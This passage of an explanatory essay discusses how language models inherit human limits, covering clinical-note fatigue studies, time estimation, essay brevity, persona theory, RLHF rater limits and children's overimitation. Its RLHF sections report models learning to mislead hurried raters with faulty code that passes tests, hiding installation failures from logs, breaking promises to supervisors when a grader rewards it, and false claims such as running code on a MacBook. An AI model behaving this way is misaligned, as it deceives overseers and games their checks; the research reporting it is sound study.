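Fatigue may not have caused this drop. The estimate in the preprint was only about twice its standard error, and the score also depends on the patient the note describes. Someone with vague, ordinary chest pain may give the doctor little unusual to write down and may also be less likely to have a heart attack. The note would then look as if a tired doctor had written it, and the test would come back negative, even if the doctor was wide awake. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for patients' demographics and main complaint, but "chest pain" covers many different cases. This objection applies less to workload, which had little connection with the kind of patient, and workload showed no effect.

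Notes about Black and Hispanic patients had higher fatigue scores than notes about White patients, although the doctors who wrote them had not worked more days. These gaps were, respectively, more than twice and nearly four times as large as the gap between overnight notes and other notes. Doctors may be paying less attention to these patients, which would be a serious finding but would also mean that the score measures something besides tiredness.

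### Why a language model's notes look tired

In a further test, Hsu and colleagues gave a language model the first sentence of a real note, had it complete the patient's history and scored the result. The generated histories had 74% higher predicted fatigue than the doctors' own. (The preprint's abstract gives 17%, but its main text and the University of Chicago account both give 74%.)

A language model does not get tired, so the score must be responding to something else, probably predictability. Models generate text by choosing words to which they assign a high probability, and other language models will usually rate those words as probable too. The generated notes might therefore have had similar fatigue scores even if every doctor in the training data had been well rested.

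The test also gave the model only an opening sentence to work from. A doctor can write that the pain began while the patient was lifting a suitcase, because the patient said so. The model had to fill in the kind of history that such patients usually have, because it lacked the details that a tired doctor has but may leave out.

The generated notes also contained more words from a standard list of anger-related words. Hsu and colleagues give "lying" as one example, but in a hospital note that word may well describe a patient on a bed.

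Predictable writing can be good practice. A department that tells its doctors to record symptoms in a fixed order will get more predictable notes and perhaps fewer omissions.

Researchers could test directly whether language models inherit the effects of fatigue by training two copies of the same model, one on notes by doctors on their first shift of the week and the other on notes by doctors at the end of a long run of shifts. Both copies would then write up the same recorded consultations. If the second copy left out more of what patients had said, it would have learned to do so from tired doctors. Hsu and colleagues did not run this test. Their study is reasonable evidence that fatigue leaves traces in text, but it does not show that language models reproduce them.

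Whatever the cause, a generic note is less useful to the next doctor, and a doctor who no longer writes notes may skip some of the thinking that writing requires. Hsu and colleagues suggest having language models propose questions whose answers are hard to predict, so that doctors can spend the consultation on those questions.

### Human timescales for machine work

Human text might also lead an assistant to say that a job will take as long as it would take a person, even though the assistant finishes it in seconds. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code, summarising and solving puzzles, and then timed the models. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

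| Model | Typical estimate divided by actual time | Correlation between estimate and actual time | Correct about which of two tasks takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | .55 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | .35 | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | .18 | 54% |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −.06 | 46% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically gave estimates about four to six times too long, while the two small open models usually gave estimates that were too short. For the last column, Garikaparthi chose 26 pairs of tasks that were hard to tell apart, so guessing would be right half the time. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled as harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two right. It seems to have relied on how difficult each task sounded.

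Garikaparthi's explanation is that the training text describes how long such tasks take people, while the models have no access to their own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and the prompt doesn't usually specify the hardware.

Human timescales can explain only part of the error. If a model takes ten seconds to write a program that would take a programmer half an hour, an estimate six times too long is one minute, which is much closer to the model's time than to the programmer's. The small open models had presumably also trained on plenty of text about human working times, yet they mostly underestimated. Garikaparthi suggests that the larger models may have learned in a general way that AI responses take time.

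The models were no better at estimating how long a task had taken after they finished it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8 seconds. In a separate test with longer jobs, such as debugging a project with several files, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. A model that only copied human durations would have overestimated those jobs too.

The basic limit is the machine's own, because it has no clock and has to guess how long a task will take. Human text influences that guess, which can bring a human limit back into the machine's plans. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to check all 500 invoices or only a sample of 20. If it assumes three minutes per invoice, as for a clerk, the full check would seem to take 25 hours. At two seconds per invoice, it would take less than 17 minutes.

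An engineer could attach a timer and give the assistant a log of how long its earlier jobs took. Garikaparthi doubts that timestamps alone would solve the problem, but the experiments did not test this. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are also older models, and newer ones may estimate better.

### Stopping early and carrying on

Users often call an assistant lazy when it delivers less than they asked for. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they added an instruction to be exhaustive, it wrote 988. A DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712. GPT-4o also gave only five challenges in aligning AI with human values when asked for eight.

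These tests used only three prompts. Ma and Liu also raised the temperature when they added the instruction, so it's not clear how much each change contributed. For the list of challenges, the answer with the extra instruction was actually shorter, at 269 words instead of 299.

A person might stop writing after 326 words out of boredom, and a model could have learned to do the same from such people. Ma and Liu suggest two other causes: training that favours concise answers and difficulty following several instructions at once.

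Rewards could lead a model to write a short essay. Suppose post-training deducts 0.002 points for every word, and extending the essay from 326 to 988 words raises its quality score by one point. The 662 extra words reduce the total score by 1.3 points, so training favours the short essay, even if every author in the training data was tireless. A preference for brevity can also arise without an explicit penalty, for instance if the people who rate answers have little time to read them.

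If a model follows each of ten instructions 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all ten only 35% of the time. Ma and Liu cite work by Harada and co-workers that found a roughly exponential decline like this as the number of instructions grows.

In another experiment, Ma and Liu gave models 12 facts and instructions to remember, then continued the conversation for up to 200 turns, each with 400 to 800 words of distracting text. The models retained the information far better than Ma and Liu had expected, which fits poorly with the idea that models tire. Other researchers they cite found that adding irrelevant text to the input made models reason less accurately. But the length of the text caused that decline, not the time the model had spent working, so a break would not help.

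To investigate why a model stops early, an engineer could give it the same request, written as a dialogue, before and after post-training. If only the post-trained model stops early, the rewards used in post-training are probably the cause. If the pre-trained model also stops early, and does so more often when the text mentions that it is late on a Friday, it becomes much more likely that the model learned the habit from human authors.

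Some models keep working on hard puzzles instead of stopping early. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared people with six *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The main comparison used H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles that people solve by editing a grid.

The models tended to write longer reasoning on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were weak (.16 to .30). But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. The fastest quarter of people's failed attempts typically involved 16 edits to the grid, which suggests that some people gave up early. The slowest quarter typically involved 79, so others worked hard before failing.

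The models' failed attempts also contained more expressions such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", which people use when they think aloud, even after Wang allowed for the attempts' length. The models seem to have picked up people's expressions of doubt without the human tendency to give up.

The pattern was similar on a set of intuitive problems but less clear on a set about logical relations. When Wang analysed the models separately on the logical problems, their successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, as people's were. Each model made only five to eight errors, so this result could easily change with more data.

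The data also cannot show whether any particular person gives up. Wang could not link one person's attempts across puzzles, so people who worked longer on a puzzle may just have been better at it. Each model made only one attempt per puzzle, so the comparison between successes and failures partly reflects differences between models.

Even so, models that had inherited human impatience should have stopped early on the puzzles they were failing, and these models generally did not. Wang relates the difference to how much progress further work is likely to bring and how valuable that progress is. Post-training could set that value for a model. If a developer rewards correct answers and does not penalise extra steps, the model always has a reason to continue. Two assistants trained on the same human text could therefore behave differently, one writing a third of an essay and the other reasoning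 for pages about a grid, because their developers rewarded different things.

### The assistant as a character

Rewards are a less convincing explanation for some other behaviour. While running a vending-machine business, Anthropic's assistant Claude told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have miscopied a number from the screen.

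*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such cases in terms of characters. To predict what people will write, a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. When a conversation leaves something open, such as how goods will reach a customer, the model fills it in from similar characters in its training data. Many of those characters are human, so the model may write that it will deliver a parcel in person, wearing a blazer, as a human shop manager could.

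In this account, training works roughly like Bayes' rule, because each example raises the probability of the kinds of character who would give that answer. The learner at the lamp used the same rule but chose its own action, whereas the language model continues as the character would. So even when the model correctly infers that a shop manager would deliver the goods in person, it can make a promise that it cannot keep. Marks and colleagues think training does not follow this rule exactly, because models also learn some new things in post-training.

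Some of their best evidence comes from training that unexpectedly changed how models behaved on unrelated tasks. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes sense if the training made the models more likely to act as a malicious character. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, because an honest programmer might write such code on request.

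Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. Some patterns of activity appear when a model processes text by people who are sarcastic or flatter others, and strengthening those patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or flattering too. Lu and co-workers found another pattern that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

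One case that Marks and colleagues describe looks like a model copying a human limit and the harm it does. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing *Pokémon*, and its reasoning tended to get worse at the same time. A model has no racing heart to interfere with its thinking, so it may have learned to write as panicking people do, bad decisions included. But the bad play could also have come first and made the model more likely to describe a player in a panic.

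Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. Some mistakes are not very human. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 immediately after confirming it in its reasoning. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network portrayed a knowledgeable character badly, as an author might when they don't know a fact. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and most other behaviour can be explained as a poor portrayal. The principle of rational action had a similar weakness in the lamp experiments.

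Another observation suggests that post-training changes more than the Assistant. The researchers wrote the start of a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it avoids, and had the model continue the message. In one example, it gave the result leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave both results about equal chances across many versions of the test. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected the result.

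Heavier post-training may also produce more behaviour that does not come from any human character. The long, failed attempts in Wang's study could be an example, although Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models treat their written reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts.

Neither a missing clock nor a reward for brevity would produce the blazer and MacBook incidents, so they are clearer signs of inheritance than long time estimates or short essays. But each is a single incident, so they do not show how often assistants write as if they had human bodies.

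### Whether Claude's memory resembles a person's

The infants in the lamp experiment could see that their own hands were free, but a language model learns about its own situation largely from text, much of which describes people or fictional machines. Marks and colleagues point out that few fictional characters are comfortable having no lasting memory, or can coordinate with many copies of themselves. They recommend adding such characters to the training data. They cite work by Tice and colleagues in which extra descriptions of well-behaved AI systems led to better-behaved assistants.

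Anthropic also addresses the problem in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues note that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as several instances at once. When Claude considers questions about memory, continuity or experience, they want it to explore what these concepts mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its experience must mirror what a human would feel in its place.

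Their reason is partly practical, because Claude might otherwise take on human anxieties about failure or about ceasing to exist without checking whether they apply to it. Fear also distorts judgment. A person has one body and one continuous life to lose, but when a conversation with Claude ends, other instances keep running and the network that produced the conversation remains. Philosophers may disagree about whether that counts as survival, but human fear of death is not a reliable way to settle the question.

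This request resembles rational imitation because it asks Claude to consider, before adopting a human reaction, whether that reaction depends on a human situation. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to drop everything human. They use words such as "wisdom" because they expect Claude to reason with human concepts, and they think some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. They also do not assume that Claude has fewer limits than a person. An assistant that forgets each conversation has more reason than the clerk to leave notes for whoever comes next.

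Askell and colleagues warn that training is imprecise and that Claude may not turn out as they hope. Anthropic could test whether this passage has any effect by training one version of a model with it and one without, then comparing how often each version claims to be tired, promises to sleep on a problem or tries to keep a conversation from ending.

Anthropic expects to revise *Claude's Constitution*, but the web version still opens almost word for word as it did in January. In September, Suleyman (2026) still quoted the January text in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, objecting to its treatment of consciousness as an open question. Suleyman believes that AI systems feel nothing, and that a system trained to think it might be conscious will expect rights and become harder to control.

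Suleyman would therefore settle the question that Askell and colleagues ask Claude to explore. Marks and colleagues see a danger in training a model to deny that it has moral status. People usually believe they are conscious and deserve consideration, so a model that draws on human characters might portray an Assistant that privately believes this about itself but has been forced to deny it. Such a character might also resent its developer. Researchers could test for this by training some models to say they have moral status and others to deny it, then checking whether the models become less honest or more hostile on unrelated tasks.

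## Limits of the people who judge an AI's work

Some of the rewards that shape an assistant after pre-training come from people who read its answers and say which they prefer. The assistant absorbs human limits from text by imitation, but raters' limits affect it through the answers they reward. If raters are tired, it learns to produce whatever tired raters approve of rather than to imitate their tiredness.

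### From ratings to behaviour in three steps

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual procedure for human feedback training. First, developers train a language model on example requests with good answers. Next, raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, assuming that raters make a softmax choice between the two. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model from the first step.

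The raters' limits enter in the second step. A rater may have three minutes for an answer that takes an hour to check, or may see an assistant's final message but not the files it deleted. The rater also has to express everything they care about in a single choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a reward model that gives red boxes higher scores fits all the choices. It may later score a small red box above a large blue one.

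Tiredness can reverse the preference a reward model learns. Suppose rested raters prefer the more thorough of two answers 70% of the time and tired raters only 30%. If tired raters make 60% of the choices, the thorough answer wins 46% of comparisons and gets the lower score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions shared by many raters could shift choices in one direction, a bias that averaging would not remove. They offer this as a hypothesis, which will be hard to test on existing data because those data rarely record how long a rater had been working.

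In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how inconsistent raters are. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not just random. But if someone rates nearly everything close to 100, their ratings can't vary much, so leaving out inconsistent raters may select strict raters as well as careful ones.

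### Feedback as a channel of limited capacity

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the rater as a communication channel that can carry only so much information. What the person wants (U) shapes a judgement in the person's head (H), which in turn produces the feedback (Y). All of this happens in a context (S) that the learner can also see, such as the wording of the request:

U → H → Y, given S

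Limited attention and thought restrict how much of U reaches H, and the form of the feedback restricts how much of H reaches Y. The feedback therefore cannot carry more information about U than the narrower stage allows:

C = min(C of judging, C of expressing)

Cao expects judging to be the usual bottleneck, though with a thumbs-up button it could easily be expressing.

Now suppose a person could want any of M different things, all equally likely, and each calls for a different answer. If a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the error, with C in bits:

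error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

For example, a traveller asks an assistant for an itinerary without saying whether it should be cheap, avoid early starts, avoid stairs or include museums. If all 16 combinations of these preferences are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 4 bits of information. The traveller rates a draft thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives the assistant at most 1 bit. By the formula, the final itinerary will be wrong in some respect for at least 1 − 2/4, or 50%, of travellers. The actual failure rate is at least 87.5%, because one yes-or-no signal can lead to only two different final itineraries, which satisfy at most 2 of the 16 combinations.

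A real comparison usually carries less than one bit of information. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites reports from Anthropic and NVIDIA that annotators were consistent only 60% to 70% of the time. If two raters agree on 65% of comparisons and make independent mistakes, each rater is right about 77% of the time, and each comparison carries about 0.23 bits. With feedback that poor, the bound for the traveller rises from 50% to 69%.

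The formula does not include the number of ratings. The assistant would learn what a thumbs down usually means from a million other travellers' ratings, but the next traveller's rating would still carry at most one bit. This is what Cao means by saying that more labels alone cannot get past the bound.

The claim is limited because the formula assumes that the learner has to work out each new target from one piece of feedback. If the same traveller answers four yes-or-no questions, one on each point, the assistant learns everything it needs. Likewise, a developer who wants to learn one fixed standard from many raters can combine a little information from each, unless they all miss the same thing.

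The bound also requires that no answer suits two of the possible targets, and that the targets are equally likely in every context. An assistant that already knew most travellers want cheap trips could do better. Cao leaves measuring real raters' capacity to future work, so nobody can yet calculate the bound for an actual system.

Cao pairs this with an upper bound on error, which holds with probability 1 − δ for m ratings:

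error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((K + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

K measures how far training has moved the model from its starting assumptions. On average, K is at most mC plus some further terms, so the m cancels and this bound does not shrink to the training error either. With one bit per rating, and ignoring the further terms, the bound allows a gap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap grows with the capacity C, so the upper bound is not evidence that better feedback reduces error.

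The two bounds apply to the same error only under further conditions. The training data must come from the same mixture of targets, and the ratings must be independent of each other, which they are not when the rater is getting tired. The developer also needs a measure of error that depends only on the feedback and context but matches the true error on average.

Ratings can teach a model what people want, but also the quirks of the raters and the rating form. The channel's capacity limits how much the model can learn about what people want. Cao predicts that once a strong optimiser reaches that limit, further training can improve its score only by fitting the quirks. The mathematics does not prove that this will happen, because Cao has to assume a limit on how much the model can learn about the quirks, and developers can stop training early. But the prediction fits other findings. *A Long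 Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' strongest predictions, including the wrong ones, closely followed the length of the answer.

### Answers that only look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes answers better or only more convincing. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The raters saw work from models before and after training, without knowing which was which.

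| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, scored by a model of ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, scored on two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

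The share of correct answers barely changed. On one version of the question task, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

Raters typically checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model then wrote faulty programs that passed every test the raters came up with. Its code was also harder to read, so raters relied more on those tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not trying less hard.

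It is less clear how much the time limit mattered, because Wen and colleagues did not vary it. The task-specific reward model had learned from people with no time limit, yet raters still accepted far more wrong answers after the models were trained. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled raters much less often. The problem therefore comes from rewarding answers according to imperfect judgements, and haste is only one reason people misjudge.

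Even a rater with unlimited time can miss what they can't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −10, and not attempting the installation at 0. If the log mentions no installation, a trusting rater might think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried. The rater then values the log at −2, which is better than −5, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. This stops only when the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%.

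If suspicious raters assume that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, it learns instead to fill the log with detail that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues proved that, when events fully determine what the rater sees, an assistant that looks best to raters but isn't must make them overestimate its work, sacrifice some real value to stop them underestimating it, or both.

### Models that side with the grader

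The models in these studies may have learned only which kinds of answer earn approval. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its judge rewards and doing that. In most training, this strategy looks the same as doing what the developers want, because that is usually what the judge rewards.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

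The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn reward. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

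An automated process did the grading, so these results do not show models exploiting human tiredness or haste. They also come from versions without safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. But a model that aims for its judge's approval could use any information it has about what the judge overlooks. Better raters would improve such a model's behaviour only where it predicted that they would be judging it.

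### Better feedback from limited raters

If raters cannot see everything, the learner can still take account of what they saw. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, using the rater's exact beliefs about what a silent log meant. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs this precisely, but Lang and colleagues proved that small errors about those beliefs do little harm when the ratings do contain enough information.

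An AI assistant can help raters, depending on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, and using their judgments for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when these people could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence led them to accept its mistakes.

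Practice may explain part of the last improvement, because the people with assistance took part later and some had done the task before. In a later round, when raters were more experienced, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance. Showing evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

Developers can also estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to the better ones. *REALM* (2026) learns a reliability score for each rater without seeing any correct answers, and it ranked simulated raters correctly in all 15 tests. The scores themselves were less accurate when there were only two possible answers, as in a comparison. On one such task, a rater with a true reliability of 0.9 got a score of 0.28. Methods like this can find a careless individual, but if all the raters are hurried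 in the same way, their agreement makes them look reliable.

As with the moderator, response times can help here. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone cannot always reveal what a new kind of rater values, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The proof assumes that people gather evidence until they reach a fixed threshold, so a fast choice signals a strong preference. But hurried raters also choose fast, even when their preference is weak.

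A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, but the reason for it can carry much more. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on choices between a large and a small cube, then swapped the cubes' colours. On the picking task, a model trained only on choices was right 54% of the time after the swap. A model that also learned from the reason "the cube is larger", and from a second task with the colours reversed, was right 82% of the time. It was still right 78% of the time when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. However, a program that knew the right answer supplied both the choices and the reasons, and people may not know why they chose as they did.

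In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people judged the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons to plain preference learning raised its score from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. But preference learning with regularisation, a technique that limits how freely a model fits its data, scored 68% and 82% without reasons, and adding them did not raise the scores further.

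## When behaviour shaped by a limit should still be copied

Developers try to correct for raters' haste because nobody wants an assistant to reflect it. Other behaviour is worth copying even though it exists only because of a limit, sometimes even when the learner does not share that limit. The learner may not know what a step achieves, other people may care about the effort as well as the result, or the learner may have to work with people who have the limit. Some institutions also depend on limits to restrain what people do.

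### Steps with no visible purpose

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested whether chimpanzees copy a pointless step more often when they cannot see that it is pointless. An experimenter removed a bolt from the top of a box and pushed a metal tool into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. The experimenter then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out food. This was done with an opaque box and with a clear one, which let a watching chimpanzee see the barrier stop the tool.

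Six of the 12 young chimpanzees started with the opaque box and typically made 59% of their tool insertions into the useless hole. When they moved to the clear box, this fell to 6%. The other six started with the clear box and mostly ignored the useless hole. They kept ignoring it when they got the opaque box, apparently because they remembered what was inside.

By contrast, sixteen children aged three and four typically made between 71% and 80% of their insertions into the useless hole, whichever box they had, even though the experimenter had left the room and told them to do whatever they thought necessary. This behaviour is called overimitation, and it is surprising because children of this age usually understand such simple mechanisms.

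Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children not to copy unnecessary steps. They praised 63 children aged three to five for spotting such steps in how an adult opened familiar containers, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The adult then opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, included an unnecessary step, and left the room. The children performed this step far more often than a comparison group who had seen no demonstration. Those who had been best at spotting unnecessary steps copied just as much as the others.

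The researchers then told the children that the study was over and asked them, as a favour to a busy adult, to check whether the toys were back inside the objects. Many still performed the needless steps. The researchers directly warned another 29 children that the adult might do something silly and told them to leave it out, but the warning made no detectable difference.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as clues to how an object works. But the children did not copy every detail. When the adult turned a metal cage by an awkward handle, 78% of the children who also turned it found an easier way to do so.

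Other researchers favour social explanations. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a view that children take the needless step to be a rule everyone ought to follow. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) summarises an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds saw one person open a box efficiently and another do it inefficiently. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method if the person who had shown it was in the room, and tended to use the efficient one when alone. These children could evidently keep themselves from copying the extra step, but unlike the children in the 2007 experiments, they had seen someone succeed without it.

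A wish to please the demonstrator cannot explain all copying of needless steps either. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had someone posing as a visitor open it with needless steps. Most of the children and adults who saw this copied all the steps, although nobody appeared to be teaching them and they did not know they were in an experiment.

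The causes of overimitation are still unclear, partly because the experiments are hard to compare. In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out that researchers use different tasks, rewards, demonstrators and ways of scoring. A child who opens a box to get a sticker may copy more carefully just because the sticker is attractive.

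### When ignorance is a reason to copy

People can wrongly conclude that a step does nothing. This is a risk of the chimpanzees' approach, which drops steps that seem useless, even though it looks more sensible than the children's. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a starchy root containing compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

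A cook who only boiled the cassava roots would save a lot of work and still remove the bitter taste. Nobody would fall ill that evening, but enough cyanide can remain to damage the thyroid and nerves over several years, and by then it would be hard to connect the illness with the missing steps. Henrich recounts that Portuguese traders took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

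The cooks' limit is that they cannot measure cyanide. With a test kit, they might find a quicker method that is just as safe. A learner without a test kit has the same limit and should keep the slow method. This is *causal opacity*, in which someone can carry out a procedure without being able to see how it works.

If p is the probability that a step matters, L the loss from leaving it out when it does, and c the cost of the step, then the learner should copy the step when:

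p × L > c

Suppose the extra steps take a household 50 hours of work a year, and chronic poisoning would be as bad as losing 10,000 hours. The household should keep doing the steps if there is more than a 0.5% chance that they prevent the poisoning, even if they probably don't.

A learner who does not know whether a step matters has most reason to copy it when skipping it could cause serious harm that is slow to appear. Someone who skips a step on the puzzle box finds out within seconds whether it mattered, and can try again. Nobody can safely test the steps for preparing cassava this way, because a year without symptoms does not show that the food is safe.

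The survival of a tedious custom for centuries is only weak evidence that it does some good if people copy customs whether or not they work. Suppose a learner thinks that a step is equally likely to be useful or useless, and that 80% of useful steps survive for 200 years. If people drop most useless steps, so that only 20% survive, then a surviving step has an 80% chance of being useful. But if people copy everything faithfully, perhaps 70% of useless steps survive too, and the chance is only 53%. The faithful copying that preserves the cassava method also preserves steps that do nothing and some that do harm, such as bloodletting, which doctors practised for many centuries.

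*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* notes that demonstrators may also include a step through habit, error or inexperience. A learner can therefore trust a step more when many people have kept it independently than when it comes from one person's routine. People who do the same job without the step are especially informative, if the learner can follow what happens to them for long enough.

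An AI system will often know more than the person it watches. If it can measure cyanide, it can check what each step of the cassava method does, and it should look for the quickest method that passes the test. But a system can also overestimate how much it sees. An assistant could read every line of the clerk's accounting program and correctly conclude that holding a new supplier's first invoice for a day has no effect there, but miss the delay's role in the fraud check, which happens at the bank.

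### Acts whose effort carries meaning

Some inefficient acts have a social purpose, which inspecting a mechanism would not reveal. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, found signs that 15-month-olds already draw conclusions from such acts. The infants watched animated characters move through mazes. One character took a winding path because walls blocked any shorter route. Another took an equally long and winding path even though a much shorter one was open.

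Sixteen infants watched a third character follow each of the other two along its path. In a new scene, this follower approached one of them. The infants looked for an average of 21.4 seconds when it approached the efficient character and 14.0 seconds when it approached the inefficient one. The longer looking suggests surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the follower to prefer the inefficient character.

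For another 16 infants, the third character had only watched the other two. These infants looked for 10.1 seconds when it approached the efficient character and 17.5 seconds when it approached the inefficient one. They apparently expected it to prefer the efficient character, whereas infants expected the opposite when the third character had copied both paths.

Bas and Mascaro propose that sharing a needless detour is better evidence of a social tie than sharing a sensible route. Suppose an open maze has 20 equally good winding paths. A stranger would take the same one as someone else 5% of the time, whereas a follower always would. Seeing two characters take the same winding path therefore makes the odds that one is following the other 20 times higher. If walls leave only one route, a stranger and a follower would both take it, so the match is not evidence of following. The head touch with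 full hands was uninformative for the same reason.

The study does not show what kind of tie the infants had in mind, and Bas and Mascaro acknowledge that the infants may have noticed only that one character was unpredictable. Children also do not always copy an inefficient action more when people perform it together. Rizvanović and colleagues showed 101 children aged three to six a box-opening routine with a needless step, performed by one adult or by two together. They expected the most copying when two adults had coordinated the needless step, but the children copied it at similar rates in every condition.

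A learner that infers only physical goals will miss such meanings. Marin and colleagues give the example of putting a kettle on a table. In many homes any spot will do, but in some settings the kettle has to stand in one place and face a particular way. They also mention that the depth of a bow in Japan depends on the occasion and the person. A robot that treated a deep bow as a slow greeting and shortened it would be rude.

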